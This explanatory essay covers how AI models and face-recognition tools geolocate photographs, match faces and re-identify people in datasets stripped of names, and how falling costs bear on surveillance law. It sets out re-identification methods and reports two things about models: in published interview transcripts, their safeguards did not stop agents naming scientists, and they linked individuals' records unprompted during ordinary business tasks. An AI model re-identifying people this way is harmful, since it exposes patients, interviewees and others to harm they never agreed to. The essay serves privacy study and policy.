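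In an example from Anthropic, Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town. Two weaker models started from a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand and got stuck on it. One settled on Wellington, and the other eventually chose Melbourne, which fitted neither pub. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, Grok mistook a picture of floods in Spain for one of Venice. The testers noticed that once a model had the place wrong, it often got the date and the photographer wrong as well.

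People cannot easily predict which photographs AI models will be able to locate. The Paper's fact-checkers ranked their ten photographs by difficulty beforehand and judged a Los Angeles street with a bus stop sign and a well-known building to be the easiest. It came seventh in the models' combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. The models did best on a Spanish scene of medium difficulty, which all six tools placed within a kilometre. People therefore cannot reliably judge whether a photograph is safe to post by whether they could place it themselves.

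Models also do better in some regions than in others, with scores up to 42.7% higher in *Where on Earth?*. A model trained on few pictures of a region has less to recognise, and retrieval has fewer images to compare. This gives some protection to people in rarely photographed places, but it also makes wrong answers about them more likely. For example, a model may place an unfamiliar village in a better-known country that looks similar.

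The effect of a photograph's age is less clear. Shops close and owners repaint houses, which removes details that identify an exact spot. Yet the Flickr collection that Anthropic drew on contains nothing uploaded after 2014, and the models still placed nearly a quarter of the pictures within a kilometre of where they were taken. Pictures ten or fifteen years old evidently still contain plenty of clues, though one from the 1950s might not. Editing can make a photograph harder to place than age does. Cropping may remove the only useful clue, and mirroring a street scene puts the traffic on the wrong side of the road.

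Most models rarely decline to answer, even when they can't reliably place a photograph. In Bellingcat's test, the commercial service GeoSeer declined four of the 52 pictures and Mistral's model declined one. Bellingcat had asked for a single set of coordinates, which may have encouraged guessing. An anonymous website, *AI Geolocation Benchmark*, reports that models stated an average confidence of 84% and were right 87% of the time, but some were overconfident, as in the authorship tests.

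A model's explanation doesn't establish whether its answer is right either. Georgia Tech found that models nearly matched top players at finding places but explained their answers poorly. After The Paper's test, ChatGPT wrote that it had not actually used Google Earth to match the terrain in three dimensions. To check an answer, a user has to compare the picture with the proposed place on a map. This takes minutes when the place is right, much less time than finding it unaided, so the need to check protects people less here than it does when an investigator tries to prove who owns an account.

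### Faces in a crowd

Street photographs also show passers-by. Hundreds of people might see a woman's face as she walked through a city centre, but hardly any of them could find out her name, because matching a face to a name used to require someone who knew her or a very long search. A person looking at one portrait a second, without sleep, would need almost 32 years to get through a billion pictures.

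Face recognition removes most of that work. A program finds each face in a picture, turns it to a standard position and converts it into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Developers train the program on many pairs of pictures, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person produce embeddings that are close together, even if the person has aged or grown a beard, and pictures of different people produce embeddings that are further apart. The individual numbers don't stand for features anyone could name, such as the length of a nose.

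To identify a stranger, the program runs a nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored faces whose embeddings are closest to hers. An index groups similar embeddings in advance, so the program can skip most of the collection and return results within seconds. The results usually include a link to the page where each picture appeared. If one of those pages is a sports club's list of prize winners, the user can find her name there.

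Police forces had been able to search their own collections of photographs for years. Services open to the public then let everyone else do similar searches, and extended them to pictures from across the web. In 2016 the Russian photographer Egor Tsvetkov photographed strangers on the St Petersburg metro and found many of them on the social network VKontakte with FindFace, an app open to anyone. Within weeks, others were using it to expose women who had appeared in pornography. PimEyes, a later service, charges a monthly fee to search for faces on ordinary websites. 404 Media has verified that some sites can find a person's profile on the dating app Tinder from a photograph. The sites' owners advertise them as a way to catch a cheating partner.

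A face search costs the user a few cents or dollars and takes no skill. It works even on people who have been careful, because the matching picture may come from an employer, a wedding guest or a local newspaper. A face is also harder to replace than a pseudonymous account, which its owner can abandon for a new one if it becomes known. The availability of these services varies by place because some laws forbid companies to collect faces without consent.

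### Wrong matches in a very large pool

Any face search can confuse two people who look alike, and the risk rises with the size of the collection. Let f be the chance that the program wrongly matches the searched face to a given other person, and N the number of other people in the collection. The expected number of wrong matches is N × f, and if the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^N. The table uses an invented error rate of one in a million.

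| People in the collection | Expected wrong matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | almost 100% |

The same program would work very well for unlocking a phone, where it compares the user with only one stored face. In a search of a billion people, it produces about a thousand lookalikes. If the collection contains a clear picture of the right person, that picture will probably rank near the top. If it doesn't, the top result is an innocent lookalike, just as matching accounts produces false matches when the target is absent. As with accounts, a stricter threshold helps but loses correct matches, especially when the original picture is blurred or taken from above.

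A detective may then compare the two pictures and see a strong resemblance. That adds little evidence, because the program selected the most similar face out of millions, and a search that large is bound to find someone who looks similar. A strong resemblance would mean more in a small group of suspects, where it would be unlikely to occur by chance. The detective needs evidence unrelated to the face, such as where the person was on the day of the crime.

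Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, went to jail because nobody obtained such evidence in time. *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (Janos, 2026) traces her case to a series of bank frauds in North Dakota. Police in West Fargo ran the photograph from an identity document the suspect had used through Clearview AI, a law enforcement service that holds billions of pictures, many from the web. The search flagged Lipps, and in July 2025 US Marshals arrested her at home in front of four children she was looking after.

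According to a fundraising page that her lawyer verified, Lipps had never been to North Dakota, and her bank transactions showed that she was in Tennessee throughout. She says a detective released her after they discussed the transactions for five minutes. By then she had spent more than five months in jail. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she is suing for $10 million. Fargo's interim police chief conceded that the investigation "could have been more complete", but he did not clear her and said prosecutors might refile the charges.

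The search took seconds, and the check that freed her took almost as little effort. The police had little reason to hurry, because the delay hurt her rather than them. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, including that of a man who told officers he had been over 300 miles away. We can't calculate an error rate from this count without knowing how many searches the police ran. The count probably also leaves out people who had no alibi or no lawyer to make their case public.

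Police rules often say that a face match is only a lead. The department in Florence, Kentucky, had such a rule, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio. One of its detectives arrested Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in November to dismiss the case, and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge did not decide whether the detective relied on the match alone.

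## Re-identifying people in datasets stripped of names

Hospitals, courts and companies often share records about individuals after removing the names. The records stay useful because a study of asthma, for example, needs patients' ages and treatments but not their identities. Re-identification usually relies on facts that identify nobody by themselves, such as a date of birth. It used to require a specialist who could write a matching program for the particular dataset.

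### Birth date, postcode and sex

In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Papers on re-identification still open with this figure, including the one by Lermen and colleagues.

A rough calculation shows why the share is so high. Suppose a postcode has 8,000 inhabitants. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give about 58,400 combinations, so each resident shares a combination with an average of 0.14 other people. The chance that nobody shares it is e^−0.14, or 87%. In a postcode of 25,000 people, the chance is 65%. Philippe Golle repeated Sweeney's estimate with the 2000 census and got 63%.

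Sweeney had already used such a combination to find the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. The state had given researchers the hospital records of its employees without their names. For $20, she bought the voter list of Cambridge, where Weld lived. Six voters had his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three who lived in his postcode.

Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed a remedy called k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if each record matches at least k − 1 others on all the facts an outsider might know. Publishers usually achieve this by making those facts less precise. In this invented example, each patient's exact details are unique (k = 1), but the released version has k = 3.

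| Exact details | Released as | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1961, 02138, female | 1960s, 0213*, female | Asthma |
| 2 September 1964, 02139, female | 1960s, 0213*, female | Diabetes |
| 30 November 1968, 02138, female | 1960s, 0213*, female | Depression |
| 5 January 1972, 02141, male | 1970s, 0214*, male | Hepatitis C |
| 19 June 1975, 02142, male | 1970s, 0214*, male | Hepatitis C |
| 8 August 1979, 02141, male | 1970s, 0214*, male | Hepatitis C |

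Someone looking for the woman born in 1964 can only narrow the search to three records, so a guess has a one-in-three chance of being right. The three men have less protection because they all have hepatitis C. A neighbour who knows that one of them is in the data learns his diagnosis without knowing which record is his.

In practice, data publishers use larger groups. The US Medicare agency hides any count below 11. *PrivMeSA* (2026), which tests how much medical AI systems reveal, follows that rule and treats a patient as re-identifiable when ten or fewer people fit the description. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites a re-identification risk threshold of 0.09, or about one in 11, from Ontario's privacy commissioner.

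### The Netflix ratings

A publisher applying k-anonymity has to guess which facts an outsider might know, which is feasible for a table with a few columns. In 2006 Netflix released the film ratings of nearly half a million subscribers, with a number in place of each name, for a competition to improve its recommendations. The ratings covered about 18,000 films. A friend might know a subscriber's opinion of any of them, and hardly any two subscribers had rated the same set.

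Arvind Narayanan, who later worked on identifying bloggers by style, and Vitaly Shmatikov published an attack on this dataset in 2008. Suppose an attacker knows roughly what a colleague thought of a few films and when she watched them. The program compares these facts with every subscriber's record and adds up a score. A film counts if the rating and date roughly agree, and its weight is

1 / log(number of subscribers who rated it)

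With natural logarithms, a blockbuster that 200,000 people rated adds 0.08 to the score, and a documentary that 50 people rated adds 0.26. The rare film counts for about three times as much because few other subscribers could match on it by chance.

The program accepts the best-scoring record only if its score is well above the second-best. It divides the gap between the two scores by the standard deviation of all the scores and compares the result with a threshold, say 1.5. If the best record scores 0.9, the next 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the result is 5 and the program reports a match. If the second record scores 0.85, the result is 0.5 and the program gives no answer. This rule reduces false matches when the colleague isn't in the data.

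Narayanan and Shmatikov calculated that eight film ratings, with dates accurate to within 14 days, would single out 99% of the subscribers in Netflix's dataset, even if two of the ratings were wrong. For 68% of subscribers, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. They also compared the dataset with public reviews by about 50 users of the film site IMDb and found two apparent matches.

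The attack needed two experts and a purpose-built program. Ko and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do the same with only general instructions in plain English. They sampled 1,000 Netflix subscribers and took two to eight of each subscriber's ratings. They changed about half of these ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks, then gave them to the agents. The older method in the table allows for date errors of that size.

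| Ratings known | Older method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The experiment shows that the attack no longer requires anyone to design it. With four or more ratings, the agents did about as well as the program. The results for two ratings are less certain, because Claude's score varied widely between samples and the older method gives no answer in close cases, which may explain part of GPT-5's lead. The test was also much easier than an attack on the full dataset, since it used a pool of 1,000 in which every target had a record.

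### Places and times

Records of movement are even more distinctive than film ratings. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave each phone's location to the nearest antenna and the time to the nearest hour. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people. An acquaintance may well know four points about someone, such as their workplace on Monday morning, their gym on Tuesday evening, and when and where they attended a wedding and a funeral.

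Making the data coarser helped surprisingly little. "Unique in the Crowd" found that the share of unique traces falls roughly as the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would still leave about 79% as many people unique. To protect people well, a publisher would have to blur the records until they were of little use for studying traffic or the spread of disease.

### The dispute over de-identification

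Specialists in health data, including Khaled El Emam and Daniel Barth-Jones, have long objected that findings like these overstate the danger. To identify someone who is unique in a dataset, an attacker still needs a source that links the same facts to a name, and has to be sure that nobody outside the dataset fits the same description.

Barth-Jones applied this argument to the Weld case in 2012. Many adults in Cambridge were missing from the voter list, so it couldn't be used to rule out an unregistered man with the same birth date and postcode. The match was convincing largely because Weld was the governor and the press had reported his collapse and hospital stay. Few patients' hospital stays can be confirmed from press reports. The Netflix result has the same gap between uniqueness and identification. Almost every subscriber was unique, but the attack produced only two likely names, which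 Netflix never confirmed.

Critics also object that many demonstrations used poorly protected data. In 2011, El Emam and colleagues reviewed 14 attacks and found an average success rate of about 26%, but most of the datasets were small and did not meet existing standards for de-identification. In the one attack on health data that did meet them, researchers re-identified two of 15,000 people, or 0.013%.

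Proper standards make people in simple tables much harder to re-identify. Under the Safe Harbor method in HIPAA, the American health privacy law, a publisher removes 18 kinds of identifier. It may keep the year of birth for most patients, and the first three digits of a postcode if the area has more than 20,000 people. In an area of just over 20,000, about 125 people on average share a birth year and sex, so Sweeney's combination singles out almost nobody.

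One reply concerns incomplete datasets. Publishers often release only a sample and argue that a matching record may belong to someone else in the wider population. Luc Rocher and colleagues (2019) showed how to estimate the chance of that. Their model learns from the sample how often facts occur together, then estimates the probability p that a random person has a given combination. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else has it is

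(1 − p)^(n − 1)

If a person's combination of attributes has a probability of one in ten billion, there is about a 97% chance that no one else in a population of 330 million shares it. That chance doesn't depend on the size of the sample, so releasing only 1% of the records protects the people left out but does little for someone in the sample whose combination is that rare.

Rocher and colleagues estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly single out 99.98% of Americans. According to zachevans in *anonymous until it isnt*, their model's AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 across 210 populations. AUC here is the chance that the model ranks a random unique person above a random non-unique one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

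An attacker still has to know those 15 attributes. That used to be a serious obstacle when the target was a stranger, but it is a smaller one now that a program can extract an average of 86 personal facts from a Reddit user's posts. An attacker who is the target's colleague or former spouse never needed a voter list, because they already know the target's name and many facts about them, and they want to find only one record.

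The objection is therefore strong for tables with a few coarse columns, where re-identification rarely succeeds if the data meets proper standards. It is much weaker for long records of one person's behaviour, because no standard can make those vague enough while leaving them useful. Free text has the same problem, but until recently it was harder to exploit because only a human could read it.

### Interviews with scientists

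A publisher can calculate k for a table because it knows the columns and can guess what an attacker knows. Evert (2025) points out in *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* that most research on the subject assumes this. An interview has no columns, and a scientist's description of an unusual experiment may be as distinctive as a name. A tool that searches for names and places will leave that description in.

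In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer asked people how they use AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which discussed published work. An AI agent searched the web for publications that fitted each description. It reported very high confidence in seven matches, and Li accepted six of them after checking by hand. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

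Some of the six publications were theses, which have a single author. A match to an ordinary paper leads only to its list of authors, though details about the interviewee's role may narrow the list. The interviewer's follow-up questions made re-identification easier, because participants who were vague at first added details when asked.

Lermen and colleagues tried a similar attack on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent named 11, and the researchers judged nine correct after comparing the transcripts with the scientists' public profiles. Ko and colleagues identified six, but could not tell whether these were the same six that Li identified. Nobody has a list of the real participants to check against, so all these totals depend on the researchers' judgment. The models' safeguards against such requests did not prevent the identifications.

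Wen and Li later extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. A first pass produced 124 confident answers, but in 60 the agent had found only the published dataset. They ran promising cases up to four times and kept those in which the agent named the same person at least three times. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Repeating the search removes random errors, but the agent could still name the same wrong person each time.

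Some participants made remarks in the interviews that they might not want colleagues to read. Li mentions scientists who doubted their technical skills, criticised collaborators or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their transcripts and had been told to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for the general workforce included an assurance that people's answers would not be personally attributed to them.

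To measure how much removing names helps, researchers need to know who each person is. Wen and Li therefore used 143 of their synthetic interviews, choosing ones where at least one model had already identified the person. A standard tool that masks names, places and organisations lowered the models' average success rate from 75% to 62%, but at least one model still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. The tool changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases about a role, a project and the years it lasted.

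Models sometimes re-identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of small tables, one with names removed, that had one person in common. When the task was an ordinary business question, Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in at most 25%. The link was easy to find because each table had only ten records. Still, an analyst using such a model could learn a patient's or customer's identity by accident.

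### Court decisions

Swiss courts publish their rulings without the parties' names. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, tested whether language models could restore the names in 7,673 Federal Supreme Court rulings from 2019. The court checked the plausible guesses because only it knew the answers. The models identified one person. When the researchers tried OpenAI's GPT-4 on the 50 most promising rulings, its answer was that the person's name was not in the text.

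The researchers had linked seven rulings to newspaper articles by hand, using clues such as the length of a sentence, and had collected about 100 articles on each case. When a program retrieved the relevant passages from these articles for GPT-4, the model identified five of the seven people, although it gave the full name of only one. None of the models identified anyone without the articles, and no single article contained enough information to identify a person.

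The rulings' main protection was thus the work of finding the right articles, which an AI agent can now do. At Li's cost of 50 cents per attempt, trying all 7,673 rulings would cost less than $4,000. Nobody knows how many attempts would succeed. Most cases never reach the newspapers, and Nyffenegger and colleagues took their articles from a commercial archive that an agent might not be able to open.

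Nobody seems to have repeated the Swiss experiment with a current model. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cites it as evidence that the risk of re-identification from well-anonymised Swiss rulings is low. The closest later work is *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), which tests attacks on Wikipedia articles and on TAB, a collection of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. That court normally publishes applicants' names, so they may be in a model's training data. Success on TAB would therefore be weak evidence that a model could identify Swiss defendants.

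Overestimating the risk of re-identification also does harm. Nyffenegger and colleagues note that German courts were publishing barely 1% of their rulings in 2021, perhaps partly because they feared liability for poor anonymisation. But over a decade, at least 18 people in Switzerland asked to change their names after someone re-identified them as convicts.

### Medical notes and chatbot conversations

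Doctors' notes include details that a hospital's structured records leave out, such as how an accident happened or who came to visit. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) used a commercial tool, Microsoft's Azure AI, to remove identifiers from patient descriptions in American medical exam questions and from real conversations with ChatGPT, then tested what information remained. Their attacker knew three reworded facts from a record and looked for the record whose embeddings were closest to those of the facts.

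With untouched text, the attacker found the right medical record 92% of the time and the right conversation 97%. After the tool removed the identifiers, the rates were still 79% and 82%. An estimated 74% of the information remained available to the attacker, compared with 85% for untouched text, so the tool had removed little that the attacker could use.

These figures measure leaked information and do not show that anyone could name the people concerned. The patients in exam questions are generally invented. The attacker's three facts came at random from the record and could include a laboratory result that hardly any outsider would know. When the attacker instead knew the first three facts in the record, which often included the patient's age, sex and main complaint, the rate for medical records fell to 62%.

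In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often real patients could be re-identified. They used a standard tool to remove the identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 people from a New York hospital. They then trained a small language model to infer six facts from each note: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and neighbourhood income, and the month and year of the note. Finally, they searched the hospital's database for patients who matched the inferred facts and picked one at random.

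The best version of this attack found the right patient 0.34% of the time, or about once in 300 attempts, compared with 0.0091% for guessing the most common value of each fact. The model predicted a patient's sex with over 99.7% accuracy, and it inferred the borough nearly as well from the cleaned notes (an AUC of 0.78) as from the originals (0.83). The diagnosis alone gave an AUC of 0.59, so a hospital could not remove every clue without also removing medical information.

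The low success rate supports El Emam and Barth-Jones's side of the dispute, especially as the attacker had the full list of patients and thousands of identified notes from the same hospital to train on, which outsiders lack. But the attack was weakened by reducing each note to six broad facts, which left out the unusual details that an agent would search for on the web. The 0.34% is therefore a poor guide to what a modern agent could do with the same notes, and ethical and legal limits make that hard to test.

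Some patients also face a much higher risk than the average. The hospital's notes, with an average risk of 0.34%, would be far below Ontario's threshold of 9%, yet a patient with a rare disease and a well-known accident could be almost certain to be identified. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* proposes testing each document separately before release. A simulated attacker produces a shortlist of people who might be the patient, and the hospital withholds or further edits the document if the list is too short.

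Tools for removing identifiers also miss some of them. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model, trained on a different collection, that found only 39% of the names in one set of nursing notes, while simpler tools with dictionaries found 97%. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports identifiers that both the removal systems and the reference labels used to test them had missed, so published success rates can be too high.

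Maier (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, reports a test with 15 detectors on clinical text and concludes that replacing identifiers "has become very safe" when enough detectors are combined. This is good evidence that hospitals can remove nearly all the names, but it doesn't show what a reader can infer from the story that remains. *Anonpsy*, a tool for disguising psychiatric case histories, has to deal with those inferences. In one case described in *Anonpsy* (2026), five psychiatrists compared two disguised versions, and all five thought the one rewritten by an ordinary language model carried the higher risk of re-identification.

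### Which datasets are most exposed

The datasets most vulnerable to re-identification contain many details about each person, at least some of which also appear publicly under the person's name. Examples include location histories, search histories and long interviews about someone's work. In Wen and Li's synthetic interviews, the models confidently and correctly identified professors 51% of the time on average, but actors only 6%. A professor's university, research field and publications are easy to find online, and together they usually match only one person. Actors share their credits with a large cast, and their interviews about AI had also included fewer personal details.

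Ordinary chatbot conversations seem to fall in between. Ko and colleagues masked the names in 30 revealing conversations, chosen from 1,916, and an agent identified one person. The logs came from a group of at most 12 people, so the researchers could confirm that the name belonged to a member. The clues came from several conversations, which suggests that it is safer for a company to release single conversations than a user's whole history.

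Records with a few coarse columns and tables of counts are the least exposed to re-identification, if the groups are large. Short texts about common experiences are also fairly safe, as are records of people about whom little is public. Even those people are less protected from relatives and colleagues, who know things about them that search engines can't find.

### Why a release cannot be recalled

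A patient whose record is in a released dataset has less recourse than the owner of a pseudonymous account, who can delete old posts and hope that nobody has saved them. The patient usually doesn't know that the record is there, and the hospital cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded. AOL released its users' search histories in 2006 and withdrew them within days, but copies had already spread. Two decades later, Ko and colleagues' agent proposed names for ten of those users.

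The information available for matching keeps growing. Li rejected the seventh confident match among the scientists because the paper in question had apparently not been published yet. Once it is, the unchanged transcript may become identifiable. A newspaper article, a memoir or a data leak could likewise make a court ruling or a medical note identifiable.

Testing a dataset before release also measures only how hard an attack is at that time. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye estimated, a $100 re-identification would cost about 60 cents two years later. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that any claim of privacy based on cleaning free text "is always outdated".

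Some protections depend on a secret that can leak later. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) describes a tool that replaces names in clinical notes with invented ones and shifts the dates, using a secret key. A hospital can use a new key for each release so that outsiders cannot link one release to another. If a key leaks, the hospital can replace it for future releases, but the notes it has already shared lose that protection.

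## Police and intelligence work limited by staff time

Police and intelligence services can obtain many records that are closed to the public, and they can afford investigations that no blackmailer would pay for, but they have always lacked staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and also had well over 100,000 informants. Even so, it could not follow everyone, because watching one person around the clock takes several officers, and somebody then has to read their notes.

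The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, so officers usually need a judge's warrant to search. But following someone along a public street did not count as a search, so officers could lawfully tail anyone. Few people had to worry about this because the police had too few officers to follow many people.

Justice Samuel Alito described this protection in the Supreme Court case *US v. Jones* (2012). The police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspected drug dealer's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching the car constantly for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case. He concluded that, in investigations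 of most crimes, tracking a car for that long counts as a search, even if the car stays on public roads.

All nine justices agreed that there had been a search, but the majority relied on officers having attached something to the car, so its reasoning does not protect a person whom the police track through a phone. Alito's reasoning, which four other justices shared, would cover that person too. However, he gave no figures and did not set a time limit, saying only that four weeks was too long.

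### The price of following someone

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates an FBI agent's pay and benefits at about $131,000 a year for 2,600 hours of work, or $50 an hour. A suspect can easily notice or lose a single agent on foot, so covert surveillance normally takes about five, placed so that one of them can follow whichever way the suspect turns.

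| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car and a radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone company's location data | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

A beeper is a transmitter that lets agents follow a suspect from a few miles behind, but two agents still have to sit in the car. Fitting and removing a GPS tracker takes four hours of agents' time, which costs $200, and there is a $40 monthly fee. Nobody has to be on duty while the tracker is running.

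Bankston and Soltani propose a legal test based on these costs. Under it, using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if the technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. The test matches what the justices had already decided. In 1983 the Court had allowed the police to follow a car with a beeper, which costs a little under half as much as using five cars. Over 28 days, GPS is almost 300 times cheaper than a beeper.

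They admit that ten is a somewhat arbitrary number. By their figures, a beeper costs $200 to fit and remove plus $105 an hour, so after about 21 hours it has cost ten times as much as the $240 GPS tracker. If a court compared totals, the police could track a car by GPS for an afternoon without a warrant but not for a whole day. The test could also miss a series of smaller improvements, because it compares each technique with the previous generation. If three new techniques in a row each cost a quarter as much as the one before, the price would fall 64-fold without any single drop being tenfold.

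The estimates also cover only the cost of acquiring the data, not the cost of reviewing it, which language models reduce.

### Restoring an earlier balance

*An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, by the law professor Orin Kerr (2011), gives a more general account of how courts respond to such changes. Kerr imagines a "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor the police have any tools. Each new tool then favours one side, and judges change the rules to restore the earlier balance. For example, the police can search a car without the warrant they would need for a house, because cars helped criminals. Thermal imagers helped the police, so officers need a warrant to point one at a home. Kerr advises the Supreme Court to wait until a technology has stabilised before ruling on it, since an early ruling may misjudge what the technology will do.

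Slobogin (2012) objects that Kerr's theory is a form of originalism, the view that the Constitution should keep the meaning it had when it was adopted, and has the same faults. He also thinks that most of Kerr's examples, including the thermal imager, support the theory weakly. Kerr replies in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* that judges need not go back to 1791 and can start from any time before the new technology arrived. That makes the theory easier to apply but gives judges more freedom to choose a starting point that supports the result they want.

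*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) fits the theory well. Investigators had obtained, without a warrant, 127 days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. Under earlier rulings, the Fourth Amendment did not protect information people had given to a business such as a bank. The Court made an exception, partly because the police could now reconstruct anyone's past movements easily and cheaply, without having decided in advance whom to follow. Kerr, in *The Carpenter Adjustment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), calls the ruling the Court's equilibrium-adjustment for this kind of network data.

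The Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) arose from a 2019 robbery in Virginia, in which a man took $195,000 from a credit union. After several weeks without a suspect, the police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone within a set area at a set time. Google gave them nameless records of 19 users who had been within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Officers picked nine of these for a closer look, then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. Google received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

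On June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices held that the police conducted a search by obtaining Chatrie's data, even though it covered only two hours. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Google's records located a phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes, and that the police could look back at any place they chose with no real effort. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result because he considered the records Chatrie's property.

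Alito dissented, complaining that a warrant now seems to depend only on whether a method obtains location data easily with technology that did not exist in "an earlier age". This can be reconciled with his opinion in *Jones*, where he objected to the length of the tracking. Police have always been able to afford to follow a suspect for two hours, which costs $550 with five cars at Bankston and Soltani's rates. But they could not, at any price, go back and follow an unknown person for two hours in the past, so a test based on a ratio of costs has no figure to use for that kind of surveillance.

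Unlike the majority, Kerr (2026) argued in a brief to the Court that obtaining Chatrie's records was probably not a search. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of his recent book, explains that he settles most digital questions by analogy with physical ones and adjusts the rules only when a technology upsets the balance dramatically. Here the old balance can fairly be described in two ways. Police could always ask witnesses who had been near a bank, but they had no way to list everyone who had been there. The theory explains why courts react to falling costs, but a judge still has to decide which of these facts the new rule should preserve.

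The federal appeals court in Richmond must still decide whether the warrant was valid, a question the justices left to it. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former magistrate judge and law professors have urged the court to find the warrant too broad. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported in October that the court had set a hearing. Chatrie may well stay convicted either way, because courts usually admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a warrant. Google has changed how it stores location data, so the police can no longer use this procedure.

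### Collecting data and understanding it

These rulings all concern how the police get data. Working out what it means used to be a separate and often bigger obstacle. On September 10, 2001, the US National Security Agency intercepted two messages in Arabic, one saying that the next day was "zero hour". Its linguists translated them on September 12. Three years later, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had more than 120,000 hours of untranslated terrorism-related recordings, which would take one person about 60 years of full-time work to listen to once.

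In a December 2023 essay for *Slate*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance from spying. A detective hired to put a woman under surveillance would report where she went, whom she met and what she bought, while one hired to spy on her would bug her home and report what she said. Schneier argues that the internet made surveillance cheap enough to apply to everyone, because phones and websites record movements, contacts and purchases automatically. Spying stayed expensive because a person had to listen to the conversations and understand them. Language models can now do that, so he expects mass spying to follow mass surveillance. An agency could ask who has discussed a certain subject, or how a rumour spread, without choosing a suspect first.

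Suppose an agency records an hour of calls a day from each of 1,000 people. Listening to all the calls would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts every day. At 150 words a minute, the transcripts would come to nine million words a day, and processing them with a model at $1 per million words would cost $9. That price is invented, but even if it were a hundred times higher, the total would be far below the wages of 125 people.

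Schneier offered a forecast without measurements. The law also limits how far it applies, since American police generally need a court order to listen to private calls, however little work that takes. The change therefore matters first for material that agencies may already read or have already collected, such as public posts, seized phones and camera footage. Software changes what a camera network can do, because nobody has to watch the footage. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* describes "real-time crime centers" in American cities, where software now analyses what the cameras, number-plate readers and gunshot detectors pick up.

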